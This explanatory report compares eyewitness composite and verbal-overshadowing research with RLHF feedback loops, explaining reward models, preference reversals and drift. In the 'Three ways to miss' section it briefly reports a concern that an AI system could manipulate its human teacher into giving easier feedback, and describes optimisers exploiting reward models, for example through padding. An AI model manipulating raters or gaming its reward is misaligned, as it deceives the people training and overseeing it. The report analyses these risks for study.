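# When iterative human feedback drifts away from what the person wanted

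## Targets, descriptions and feedback loops

Iterative human feedback is a way of making something that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person looks at a draft, says or shows what is wrong with it, gets another draft, and continues until they can't think of any more corrections. Police forces have built pictures of suspects this way for decades, and AI companies now train language models with a version of it. Reacting to a draft is easier than writing a specification, but the person can run out of corrections well before the result is right.

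Suppose a woman sees a robber for a few seconds and later describes him to a police artist. She says he had short, dark hair and a broad nose, and the artist draws a face. She says the eyes are too close together, so the artist moves them. After an hour, she has no more changes to suggest. The picture is a composite, a likeness based on a witness's memory. According to *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, a composite helps police find a possible suspect but does not directly identify the culprit. The woman may still feel that the picture doesn't quite look like the robber, without knowing which part is wrong.

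Suppose a man asks an AI system for a letter of condolence. He says the first draft is too long. The second is shorter, but he finds it too formal. The third is warmer, but he objects to a line about "a better place". He can't find anything to object to in the fourth draft, yet it still doesn't sound like anything he would send.

The target is what the person actually saw or wants, as distinct from anything they say about it. The articulable part is what they can put into words. The tacit part shows in what they recognise or choose, but not in what they say. Drift occurs when the result moves away from the target over rounds of feedback, or fails to approach it while the feedback itself keeps improving.

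Drift is hard to detect in the letter example because nobody has a copy of the letter the man wanted. It is easier to detect in eyewitness experiments, where researchers choose a face, show it to the witness, and keep the photograph to compare with the finished composite. That comparison is the reason to include eyewitnesses in a discussion of AI training.

### Recalling a face and recognising one

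Recall means producing something from memory, as a witness does when the artist asks about the nose. Recognition means judging whether the thing in front of you is the thing you saw. For unfamiliar faces, recall is harder than recognition, according to *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*. *From Fingers to Faces* points out that a witness does not remember a culprit as one remembers a film star. The witness's memory is closer to a glimpse, which makes recall harder still.

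Police test recognition with a lineup, in which a witness sees a suspect among several foils, people the police know to be innocent, and is asked whether any of them is the culprit. The lineup is target-present if the suspect is guilty and target-absent if the suspect is innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a foil or reject the whole lineup, so *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) lists six possible outcomes, three for each kind of lineup. The only correct outcomes are picking a guilty suspect and rejecting a lineup that doesn't include the culprit. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking a foil is relatively harmless because the police already know the foil is innocent. Picking an innocent suspect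 is worse because it adds evidence against someone the police already suspect.

The number of correct picks depends on both a witness's discriminability, which is how well she tells the culprit from other faces, and her response bias, which is how willing she is to choose anyone. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from noisy evidence, separates the two. In the simplest version that Yang and colleagues give for lineups, every face produces a memory signal. The signal strengths for innocent faces follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those for the culprit scatter around a higher value, d′, which measures discriminability. The witness picks the face with the strongest signal if it exceeds her threshold, and otherwise rejects the lineup. For fair lineups of six, these assumptions give the following figures.

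| Witness | d′ | Threshold | Picks the culprit (target-present) | Picks the innocent suspect (target-absent) | Rejects the lineup (target-absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good memory, cautious | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 6% | 66% |
| Good memory, eager | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| Poorer memory, eager | 1.0 | 0.5 | 43% | 15% | 11% |

The cautious and eager witnesses with good memories remember the culprit equally well. Judged only by how often they find the culprit, the eager one looks better, but she also picks innocent suspects more than twice as often. The cautious witness and the one with the poorer memory find the culprit about equally often, even though their memories differ. So if a procedure makes witnesses in an experiment pick the culprit less often, it may have damaged their memory or just made them more careful. Much of the argument about composites and verbal descriptions depends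 on which of these happened. At the extreme, Wixted and Mickes (2015) point out that a witness who never rejects a lineup picks the innocent suspect in a fair target-absent lineup of six one time in six, or about 17%.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into scores

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the industrial form of correcting drafts, where they can't write down a formula for a good output. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that the human in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, instead of a designer fixing it beforehand.

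1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many such picks and train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts them.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly.
4. They collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and go round again.

Repeating the data collection matters because models write differently, so comparisons between an old model's answers are a poor guide to a new one's. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. The chapter also explains that developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, much as recognising a face is easier than recalling it. RLHF therefore already relies on recognition, and the simplest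 form of the worry, that feedback conveys only what people can put into words, doesn't apply to it directly. If RLHF drifts, at least part of the cause must be something else.

The step from picks to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model's scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices.

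The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The raters' choices don't show this either, because the chosen answer is only better than the one next to it and, as Lambert notes, both may be wrong. The 73% is also ambiguous, since it fits both a group in which 73 out of 100 people firmly prefer A and a group of 100 people who each choose almost at random. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen as factors that are all combined in this one number.

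### Preferences that appear when someone asks

All of this assumes that the target existed before anyone asked about it. That is a safe assumption for a robber's face, but psychologists have had reason for over fifty years to doubt that it holds for preferences.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair, the "P bet", offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other, the "$ bet", offered a smaller chance of a larger win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets have almost exactly the same average payoff. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the P bet should want more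 money for it, yet 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet whenever they had chosen the P bet. The reverse inconsistency was rare, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern, since it would have produced both kinds of inconsistency.

In a version with points, one student chose the safer bet all three times. He then priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

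They attribute this to the two questions prompting different kinds of thinking. People asked for a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. A choice has no such starting point. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the possible win affected people's prices but not their choices, while the difference in possible losses did the reverse.

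In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals with a list of thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals survived, though researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often build a preference while answering the question instead of recalling one they already had. Such a preference is real enough at that moment, but another question might have produced a different one.

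Preference reversals may be more limited than Slovic's conclusion suggests. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) inferred what bets were worth to people from many repeated choices between a bet and a sure sum, and the reversals largely disappeared. But they were common when the same people named prices directly. So people can be fairly consistent when asked in one way and still contradict those answers when asked in another. This is mildly good news for RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons, though it doesn't settle which way of asking reveals what people want.

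People who rate AI outputs can be inconsistent even when they are asked in the same way each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They conclude that no target lay behind those scores. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers read this as a constructed preference, since such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. They chose both examples for their inconsistency. Across all the near-duplicate pairs they found in the dataset, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more about 20% of the time. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

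The step from eyewitnesses to preference learning is therefore an analogy that needs to be tested case by case. A photograph can settle what a robber looked like, whatever the witness says later, but a preference may not be fixed and has no independent record to check. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a similar mismatch within RLHF. RLHF's methods come from control engineering, where success is clearly defined, but are now applied to language, where it often isn't. If a preference forms while the person is being asked, drift has to be measured against a stand-in for the target, such as what the person would choose again next week.

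### Three ways to miss

A feedback loop can miss its target in at least three ways, which can all occur at once. This classification is original to this report.

The feedback channel may be too narrow. If people can only use words, they can convey only the part of the target they can describe, and the rest stays as the artist or the model happened to make it. Their memory and taste are not at fault, since they would recognize the real face if they saw it.

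The person may change during the process. A witness who stares at a poor likeness for an hour might start to remember the likeness instead of the face. Early experiments reported that building a composite harmed later recognition, but a meta-analysis did not support the claim, so this is only a possibility. Preferences can change too. In experiments that *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites, researchers tricked people about which face they had preferred, and the false preference carried over into later choices. An AI system could even cause such a change. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that training may reward a system for manipulating its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

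The optimiser, the training process that pushes for higher scores, may also exploit the record of the feedback. A reward model records what raters picked, including their mistakes. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, perhaps because longer answers often contain more, then padding raises the score and training will encourage it, even though the raters never asked for padding and their wishes haven't changed. A written list of criteria can be exploited in the same way. Police sketching has no real counterpart to this, because nobody trains an artist over thousands of rounds to end a witness's complaints. We can learn a good deal from eyewitness research about narrow channels and changing memories, but very little about optimisers.

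The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If the feedback channel is too narrow, the person needs to be asked in a different way. If the person has changed, asking again may only confirm the change, so one needs evidence from before the loop began. If the reward model has been exploited, raters will dislike new outputs that it scores highly.

### Ten features, four of them nameable

As a toy example of the narrow channel, suppose a face has ten features with two settings each, such as a broad or narrow nose and a round or square chin. The user can name four of the ten. The first draft gets all four of those wrong and happens to get two of the other six right, so it matches the target on 2 of 10 features.

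In each round the user names one fault and the generator fixes it, so the match rises to 3, 4, 5 and then 6 out of 10. After four rounds the result meets all four requests on the user's checklist, so none remain for a fifth round.

That example assumes the generator leaves alone whatever the user doesn't mention. A generator that redraws the whole face every time can do worse. Suppose the third draft gets three of the four named features right and, by luck, four of the six others, for a match of 7. The next draft fixes the last named feature but changes the other six, and only one of them comes out right. The checklist score rises from 3 to 4, while the match falls from 7 to 5.

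The face that was stuck at 6 can be improved by keeping the four named features fixed and showing the user two whole faces at a time that differ in one of the remaining six. The user only has to pick the closer face, without saying what the difference is. If every pick is right, six picks settle the six features and the match reaches 10. Fewer two-way choices couldn't guarantee this, because six features with two settings each make 64 combinations, and each choice can at best halve the number that remain.

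Real users don't always pick the closer face. If they pick it 73% of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry example, one pass through the six features gets 4.4 of them right on average, for a match of about 8.4, which is still well above 6. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the 73% to 82% and the match to about 8.9, but takes eighteen choices instead of six.

The example assumes that the user's picks reflect the tacit features and that the generator varies those features. Neither is guaranteed in a real loop. If every candidate has the same wrong ears, the user can't correct them by choosing among the candidates. Real candidates also tend to differ in many features at once, so a face that the user picks for its eyes can have the wrong chin.

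## Building a face from parts, then trying to recognise it

The user in the toy example remembers the target equally well in every round. A real witness might start to confuse the face with the poor likeness in front of her, and would then correct the picture towards the wrong face. The confusion would also make her do worse at a later lineup, and psychologists have used lineups to look for it.

### The experiments that started the argument

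The best-known evidence for such damage comes from Wells, Charman and Olson (2005), in *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance*. In their first experiment, 150 people each had three minutes to look at a photograph of one of 50 faces and rate the face from 0 to 10 on ten traits, such as warm, foolish and studious. They then wrote a description of the face, according to Kempen's *It's the Thought that Counts*.

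A third of the participants, the controls, went home. Another third, the builders, made a composite with FACES, a feature-based software system in which a witness picks the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts separately. The last third, the viewers, looked at a composite that one of the builders had made. Two days later, the researchers warned everyone that the target might not be in the lineup, then showed them six photographs that included the target. They asked people who picked nobody to choose a face anyway.

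A second experiment, with 200 people, had only builders and controls. They watched a film of a simulated crime, and half of them got a lineup without the culprit. *Face composite production effects on witness memory* (Dumbell, 2008) tabulates the results for builders and controls, and Kempen gives those for viewers. These are the figures for lineups that included the target.

| Group | Picked the target | Picked a foil | Picked nobody | Picked the target when they had to choose |
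|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, controls | 84% | 6% | 10% | 94% |
| Experiment 1, viewers | 44% | 6% | 50% | 82% |
| Experiment 1, builders | 10% | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| Experiment 2, controls | 60% | 4% | 36% | 88% |
| Experiment 2, builders | 18% | 20% | 62% | 32% |

The last column is the best evidence that building a likeness harmed people's memory. If building had only made them reluctant to pick anyone, they should have caught up with the controls once they had to choose. But the gap shrank only from 74 percentage points to 64 in the first experiment, and it grew from 42 points to 56 in the second, so many builders had apparently forgotten the face. Reluctance explains the viewers' results much better. Seeing a bad likeness apparently made them doubt themselves, but their gap with the controls shrank from 40 points to 12 when they had to choose.

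The builders were also no less likely than controls to pick someone when the culprit was missing from the lineup. In those lineups, 26% of builders picked somebody, compared with 20% of controls, a difference of three people.

Wells and colleagues strongly suspected that the harm came from "having to break the face down into individual features" (quoted in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*). Garcia-Solley's *The Use of Facial Composites in Person Identification* describes three possible effects on the witness's memory that they considered. The witness might keep separate memories of the face and the composite, which compete at the lineup, the two memories might blend into one, or the composite might replace the face.

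### Twenty-three studies together

In the meta-analysis *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, which first appeared online in 2020, Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021) combined these experiments with the comparable ones they could find. It covers 2,276 people in 23 studies, ten of them unpublished. Each comparison of builders with controls on one kind of response counts as an effect, giving 56 effects: 23 for picking the target, 21 for picking a foil when the target was present, and 12 for picking anyone when the target was absent.

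Tredoux and colleagues expressed each effect as an odds ratio, which is the builders' odds of picking the target divided by the controls' odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 75% of controls and 50% of builders pick the target, the controls' odds are 3 to 1, the builders' odds are 1 to 1, and the ratio is 0.33. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the first experiment by Wells and colleagues, the ratio was about 0.02, which means the controls' odds were about 47 times the builders' odds.

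The combined odds ratio for picking the target was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.11). About 66% of controls across the studies picked the target. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 0.67 means that 57% of builders would pick it, with an interval from 44% to 68%. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and a serious one.

When Tredoux and colleagues then left out the two effects from Wells and colleagues, the odds ratio rose to 1.01, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.40. That interval corresponds to between 59% and 73% of builders picking the target. It is consistent with a typical drop of five percentage points, but not with one of 40 or 70.

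Whether building a face does any harm on average therefore depends on two results from one article. Tredoux and colleagues excluded them as outliers, meaning they were so far from the other results that they seem to come from a different process. Eight statistical checks identified the same two. Excluding them reduced the share of variation between studies that looked like real disagreement rather than chance from about 74% to 34%. A reviewer of the meta-analysis called the original effects implausibly large, and Tredoux and colleagues think the reviewer may be right.

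But an unusual result isn't necessarily wrong, and removing the results that disagree most always makes the remaining data look tidier. Tredoux and colleagues looked for a flaw in the method that would justify removing the results and found only two speculative explanations. The first experiment used the same photograph at the viewing and in the lineup, so people could recognise the picture instead of the face. It also gave them three minutes with the face, when 16 seconds is typical. But the identical photograph should have helped the builders as well as the controls. Neither explanation works for the second experiment, in which people saw the culprit on film for about 21 seconds and the builders still did far worse.

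It seems best to keep both numbers but not rely much on either as an average. An odds ratio of 0.67 fits neither the two experiments that found a collapse nor the 21 others. The 1.01 fits those 21 reasonably well but leaves the collapse unexplained.

Building a face did not make people more likely to pick an innocent person from the lineup. When the target was absent, 29% of builders and 30% of controls picked someone. When the target was present, builders picked foils slightly less often than controls after the two outliers were excluded, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

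### Attempts to repeat the collapse

An unpublished 2007 study by Maskow and colleagues closely followed the first experiment, including the three minutes of viewing. All of the controls and 98% of the builders picked the target. Dumbell reports that only one participant made an error.

Scores this close to 100% mean the lineups were so easy that someone with a somewhat damaged memory could still pass, so this experiment can't rule out that building a face does some harm. It does rule out the idea that following the procedure is enough to make nine out of ten people miss the target, because a drop that large would show up even with easy lineups. Maskow and colleagues then cut the viewing time to 16 seconds, which made a drop in accuracy easier to detect. In one comparison, 77% of builders and 80% of controls picked the target. In the other, 83% of builders and 93% of controls did.

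Dumbell suspects that the faces in the original lineups were more alike, so that people with a damaged memory of the face failed to recognise it but people with an intact memory still could. That would reconcile the two sets of results. Dumbell tried to test it but couldn't find foils that were similar enough either, and had to cut the viewing time to two or three seconds to keep the lineup from being too easy.

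The results in Tredoux and colleagues' table also differ by the system used. Seven studies besides the two original experiments used FACES, and in all seven the builders picked the target less often than the controls, by 2 to 21 points. If building made no difference, seven results in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 64. The builders did better than the controls in most of the studies that used E-FIT or EFIT-V, two British systems.

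This could mean that FACES does mild harm and that the average of zero hides it. In several of the FACES studies, people operated the software themselves after brief instruction, whereas a trained operator usually works E-FIT with the witness. But anyone could find such a pattern after the fact by sorting a table in enough ways, and Tredoux and colleagues avoided such sorting for this reason. One of the seven studies also averages FACES with a different kind of system. And all seven come from Tredoux and colleagues, their co-authors or their students, so the effect of the software can't be separated from that of the laboratory. Since these studies lean towards harm, though, it's hard to argue that the team's own experiments explain why it found no harm overall.

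### Longer delays, and a benefit

People in these experiments typically start building a face about eight minutes after seeing it, much sooner than real witnesses do. In the *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* experiment, 245 people watched a film of a theft and came back about two days later to write a description. Then 84 of them built a composite with E-FIT, a feature-based system, and 80 used EFIT-V, a whole-face system. In EFIT-V, the witness repeatedly picks complete faces and the software breeds new ones from those picks. The other 81 went home without building a composite. On average 20 days later, everyone tried to find the thief in a lineup of nine.

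Neither system made a significant difference, whether or not the thief was in the lineup. The researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether their data ruled out an effect larger than 0.3, on a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. The largest effects consistent with the data were 0.13 with the thief present and 0.20 with the thief absent. The 0.3 limit is generous, since the same researchers describe 0.31 as a medium effect, but the effect in the first experiment by Wells and colleagues comes out at 0.74, well above that limit.

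As in the original experiment, the controls had also described the face. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of building the face, but it can't detect any harm from describing it, which would affect both groups equally.

Garcia-Solley found no effect on lineup performance either, after two days or after ten weeks.

Davis and colleagues (2014) found a benefit from building a composite. As Garcia-Solley recounts, 63% of people who had used E-FIT and 70% of those who had used EFIT-V later picked the target, against 45% of controls. In a second experiment with EFIT-V, the figures were 49% and 35%. The builders also picked foils about half as often as the controls did, so they weren't just more willing to pick someone. A follow-up with the same system, *Holistic facial composite construction and subsequent lineup identification accuracy* (Davis, Thorniley and colleagues, 2016),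 found almost no difference, with 35% of builders and 32% of controls picking the target.

The benefit most likely comes from practice. People in the 2014 experiments built the composite within half an hour of seeing the face and viewed the lineup no more than 32 hours later, so building may have helped them rehearse the face while the memory was fresh. A 1981 Identi-Kit study by Mauldin and Laughery supports this explanation. People who built composites in that study also did better than the controls, but their advantage was smaller after two days than immediately. If practice is the reason, real witnesses would rarely benefit, because they may wait weeks for a lineup.

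### Doubting the memory

Builders may also do worse at a lineup even if they haven't forgotten anything. Someone who has struggled for twenty minutes to get a nose right may conclude that her memory is poor and decline to pick anyone. This changes her response bias but not her discriminability, so forcing her to choose should remove the builders' disadvantage.

In Kempen's first experiment, participants saw a face for five seconds, and some of them then built a composite of it with FACES. Two days later, 65% of the controls and 44% of the builders picked the target from a lineup. But when those who had picked nobody had to choose, the total rose to 74% in both groups, or 32 people out of 43. Two of the six lineups were also flawed, because people who had only read a description of the target could pick it out far too often. Without those lineups, the original gap shrank from 21 points to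 13 and was no longer statistically significant, although the loss of significance partly reflects the smaller sample.

Kempen's later thesis, *What Big Teeth You Have* (2012), tested more directly whether breaking a face into features impairs recognition. One group chose individual features without assembling them into a face. They picked the target from a lineup less often than controls, so choosing features was enough to produce the apparent impairment. But they missed the target by rejecting the lineup rather than picking foils, and when forced to choose, they did as well as controls. It is hard to attribute their lower rate to a false face in memory, since they had never assembled one.

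Dumbell's results fit less well. The target was picked by 64% of controls and 45% of builders, and with forced choice the gap was almost as wide, at 73% against 55%. With only 51 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance. The difference was significant among people who had been confident, before building anything, that they would recognise the face. Dumbell suggests that confidence might explain why the original experiments, in which people viewed the face for a long time, found so much harm. That idea is reasonable to test in a new experiment, but it came from searching through subgroups of a small pilot study, and Dumbell presents it only as a lead.

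Caution can't explain the original collapse in recognition, because forcing the builders to choose barely helped them. Nor does building a face generally make witnesses more cautious. More cautious witnesses should pick someone from target-absent lineups less often, but across the meta-analysis builders and controls did so almost equally often. Building does seem to increase caution in some experiments, particularly those using FACES, and this can look like forgetting when researchers don't force a choice.

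### Mistaking the composite for the face

The other main explanation is source confusion. A witness remembers two faces, the robber's and the one on the screen, and loses track of where she saw each one. The composite is more recent and she looked at it for longer, so it may feel more familiar. If so, she should be drawn to foils that look like her composite.

Comish tested this in 1987 with lineups that included a foil with the same errors as the witness's own composite, and builders tended to pick it. Two later studies also found that memory of a composite interfered with memory of the target. In one of them, Topp-Manriquez and colleagues used FACES and tested recognition after a week, when 16% of builders and 31% of controls picked the target. But as *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* points out, the targets in all three studies were also composites. The target and the witness's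 attempt came from the same kind of software and looked alike in ways that a person and a composite don't. None of the three studies is in the meta-analysis.

Kempen ran a similar test with a series of six faces that ranged from the target to the participant's own composite. Builders picked the target 23% of the time, and people who had only viewed a composite picked it 29% of the time. Many of those who missed it chose the composite. But the target was again a FACES picture, and there was no control group, so the faces may have been too similar for anyone to tell apart.

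With real faces, the evidence for source confusion is weak. Tredoux and colleagues suggest that most composites look too artificial to pass for a memory of a person, so witnesses notice the mismatch and discount the picture. If so, realistic composites should cause more trouble, but in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, people who had made the more lifelike EFIT-V pictures did no worse than the others. A composite's likeness to the thief, as judged by three people who knew the thief, also didn't predict whether its builder got the lineup right.

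Another witness's composite may be more dangerous. Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, reviewed ten experiments. In one, the composite gave the culprit a false feature, such as a moustache, and 41% of those who saw it later picked a foil with that feature. Nobody who saw an accurate composite, or no composite, picked such a foil. Other experiments, including a large one by Dekle, found little or no effect, and the published data had too many gaps for a meta-analysis. Recalling the face before seeing the composite reduced the harm, which is a good reason to take each witness's description before showing her anyone else's composite.

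### A poor picture from a good memory

For a feedback loop, the most informative comparison may be between how well Kempen's participants recognised a target and how well their composites depicted it. Kempen asked 33 people to match each of the 43 composites to the right one of six lineups. They succeeded 20% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, so the composites were close to useless as pictures of the targets. Yet 74% of the people who had made them could pick the target when they had to choose.

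The lineups were easy because each had, on average, fewer than three plausible members, so 74% overstates how well the builders remembered the face. Even so, they knew a good deal about it that never reached the picture. This is drift in the sense that the result fails to approach the target, and the channel from memory to picture is a more likely cause than a ruined memory. In another of Kempen's experiments, people who had seen a face did no better than chance at picking its separate features out of lineups of features, which may be where the channel fails.

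Witnesses may not notice that their composite is a poor likeness. In *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, witnesses rated their own composites 7.0 out of 10 for likeness on average, while people who knew the targets rated them 4.6. A feedback loop that stops when the witness is satisfied will therefore tend to stop too early.

None of these experiments tested the witness's memory while she was still building the face, so they can't rule out a memory disturbance that spoils her corrections but fades before the lineup.

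### The claim in policy and in court

Well before the meta-analysis, legal authorities were considering whether building a composite damages a witness's memory. Tredoux and colleagues quote a 2009 draft model policy from the Wisconsin Attorney General, which warned that witnesses who build a composite may afterwards be less able to pick out the real culprit. Two years later, in *State v. Henderson*, the New Jersey court considered the same question but held that "without more accepted research, courts cannot make a finding" on what the process does to a witness.

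The New Jersey position has held up better. The Wisconsin statement is defensible if it means only that this happened in an experiment, but a police officer would probably read it as a warning about what to expect. Tredoux and colleagues don't think the evidence supports firm policy in the other direction either. Laboratory witnesses are mostly calm, while police officers have described real witnesses breaking down in tears over the composite. Some real witnesses also keep a copy of the picture and can look at it for weeks.

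A composite can also lead to a wrongful conviction without changing anyone's memory. Police in the United States arrested Kirk Bloodsworth largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer, and he spent nine years in prison before his exoneration. But police usually ask for a composite because they have no suspect, and if they skip it to protect the witness's memory for a lineup, they may never find a suspect to put in one.

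## Putting a face or a taste into words

In several composite experiments, the control participants had also described the face, so those experiments can't show whether describing it did any harm. Psychologists have studied that question separately since 1990. It is relevant to more kinds of feedback than composites are, because most ways of correcting a draft start with the person saying something about what they want.

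### The robbery film

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half of the participants spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at eight photographs, which always included the robber, and either picked one or said that he wasn't there.

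*The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018) reports that the people who had listed capitals picked the robber 64% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had described him. In another of the 1990 experiments, the description came straight after the film, with a ten-minute break before the lineup, and the figures were 71% and 49%. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this drop in accuracy verbal overshadowing.

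The result was surprising because going over something in your mind usually helps you remember it. It was also awkward for the police, who usually need a witness's description to look for a suspect.

Later experiments found smaller losses, and some found none. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found a small but statistically significant effect, equivalent to a loss of about 12 percentage points. That estimate may have been too high, because some unsuccessful experiments seem to have gone unpublished. Most of the published experiments were small, and more of them reached statistical significance than would be expected for their size.

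### A replication with the tasks in the wrong order

In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) set out to determine the size of the effect. Thirty-one laboratories agreed to run the original experiment with the same film, photographs and instructions, and each registered its plans in advance. Schooler supplied the materials and checked the protocol.

Neither he nor anyone else noticed at first that the protocol had the tasks in the wrong order. In the experiment they meant to copy, people watched the film, waited 20 minutes, described the robber and went straight to the lineup. In the protocol, people described the robber immediately after the film and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the lineup. One of the laboratories eventually spotted the mistake. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run the experiment again in the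 intended order, and 22 of the laboratories took part.

The mistake turned out to be useful, because it produced two large experiments that differed only in timing.

| When people described the robber | Controls who picked him, 1990 | Describers who picked him, 1990 | Controls who picked him, 2014 | Describers who picked him, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film | 71% | 49% | 55% | 51% |
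| 20 minutes later, just before the lineup | 64% | 39% | 54% | 38% |

The loss was 4 points when people gave the description immediately and 16 points when they gave it after 20 minutes. The confidence interval for the 4-point loss runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the original estimate of 22 points for immediate description now looks far too high. The original estimate of 25 points for delayed description was also too high, but by less.

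The confidence interval included zero in all 31 laboratories, so none of them could have found the 4-point loss alone. In ten, the describers did better than the controls. Anyone who had counted successes and failures would have concluded that the effect didn't exist. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan, whose laboratory took part, had expected no effect and at first thought his data confirmed this, but his laboratory's difference of 5 points was almost exactly the average.

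In *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, Schooler (2014) takes the results as unequivocal support for verbal overshadowing. They do show beyond reasonable doubt that describing this robber made people less likely to pick him. But every laboratory used the same film, the same man and the same eight photographs. With thousands of participants, the estimate for that one face is very precise, but the results don't show how much the effect would vary for other faces.

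### Does the wait before describing matter, or the wait after?

Unlike those who described the robber early, people who described him late had waited 20 minutes since seeing him and went straight from describing him to the lineup. Either difference could have caused the larger loss.

Schooler explains why this matters for the police. Witnesses rarely describe a culprit within minutes of a crime, so if the wait before the description causes the loss, most real witnesses are at risk. Witnesses also rarely see a lineup right after describing someone, so if the loss depends on having just written the description, it may hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

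In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023) varied the first wait. They showed the same film online to 4,501 American adults, who described the robber or listed countries and capitals 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes later. A second study, of 3,174 people, used waits of 11, 12.5 and 14 minutes. All the lineups contained the robber.

| Minutes between film and description | Controls who picked the robber | Describers who picked him | Loss in points |
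|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0% | 29.4% | none |
| 10 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 0.7 |
| 11 | 32.3% | 29.1% | 3.1 |
| 12.5 | 35.4% | 30.0% | 5.4 |
| 14 | 34.8% | 26.9% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 30.0% | 22.7% | 7.3 |
| 20 | 29.8% | 23.9% | 5.9 |

The average loss was 0.2 points for waits of 5 and 10 minutes and 7 points for waits of 14 minutes or more, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Protzko and colleagues conclude that the effect starts between 12 and 14 minutes, but their data don't establish the timing that precisely. The loss at 15 minutes is 6.5 points larger than the loss at 10, but that difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could easily produce it. Their test for a sudden onset fits a curve to only seven averages.

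The wait after the description seems to matter less, at least when it is short. The 14-minute group went straight to the lineup and the 15-minute group first did a number puzzle for five minutes, yet accuracy fell by about the same amount in both. A longer break might still help. In the first study, everyone saw the lineup 25 minutes after the film, so the people who described the robber early also had the most time to recover. Finger and Pezdek (1999), in *The effect of the cognitive interview on face identification accuracy*, found that a delay before the lineup reduced the harm, and called this a "release" from overshadowing.

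Protzko and colleagues found that describing the robber for one minute did as much harm as describing the robber for five. After a 20-minute wait, 30.5% of controls and 22.6% of describers picked the robber. In pilot tests, the effect appeared on desktop computers but not on phones and tablets. Nobody has explained this difference, but it suggests that the effect depends on details that have little to do with language.

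*The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) argues that chat is a poor way to analyse data, partly because users must put into words what they see on a chart. It says verbal overshadowing is strongest when people describe something immediately after seeing it, and cites Meissner and Brigham. The 2014 replication found the opposite, with a loss of 4 points for an immediate description and 16 for a late one. Meissner and Brigham's finding was about the interval between the description and the lineup, with the effect more likely when the lineup followed immediately.

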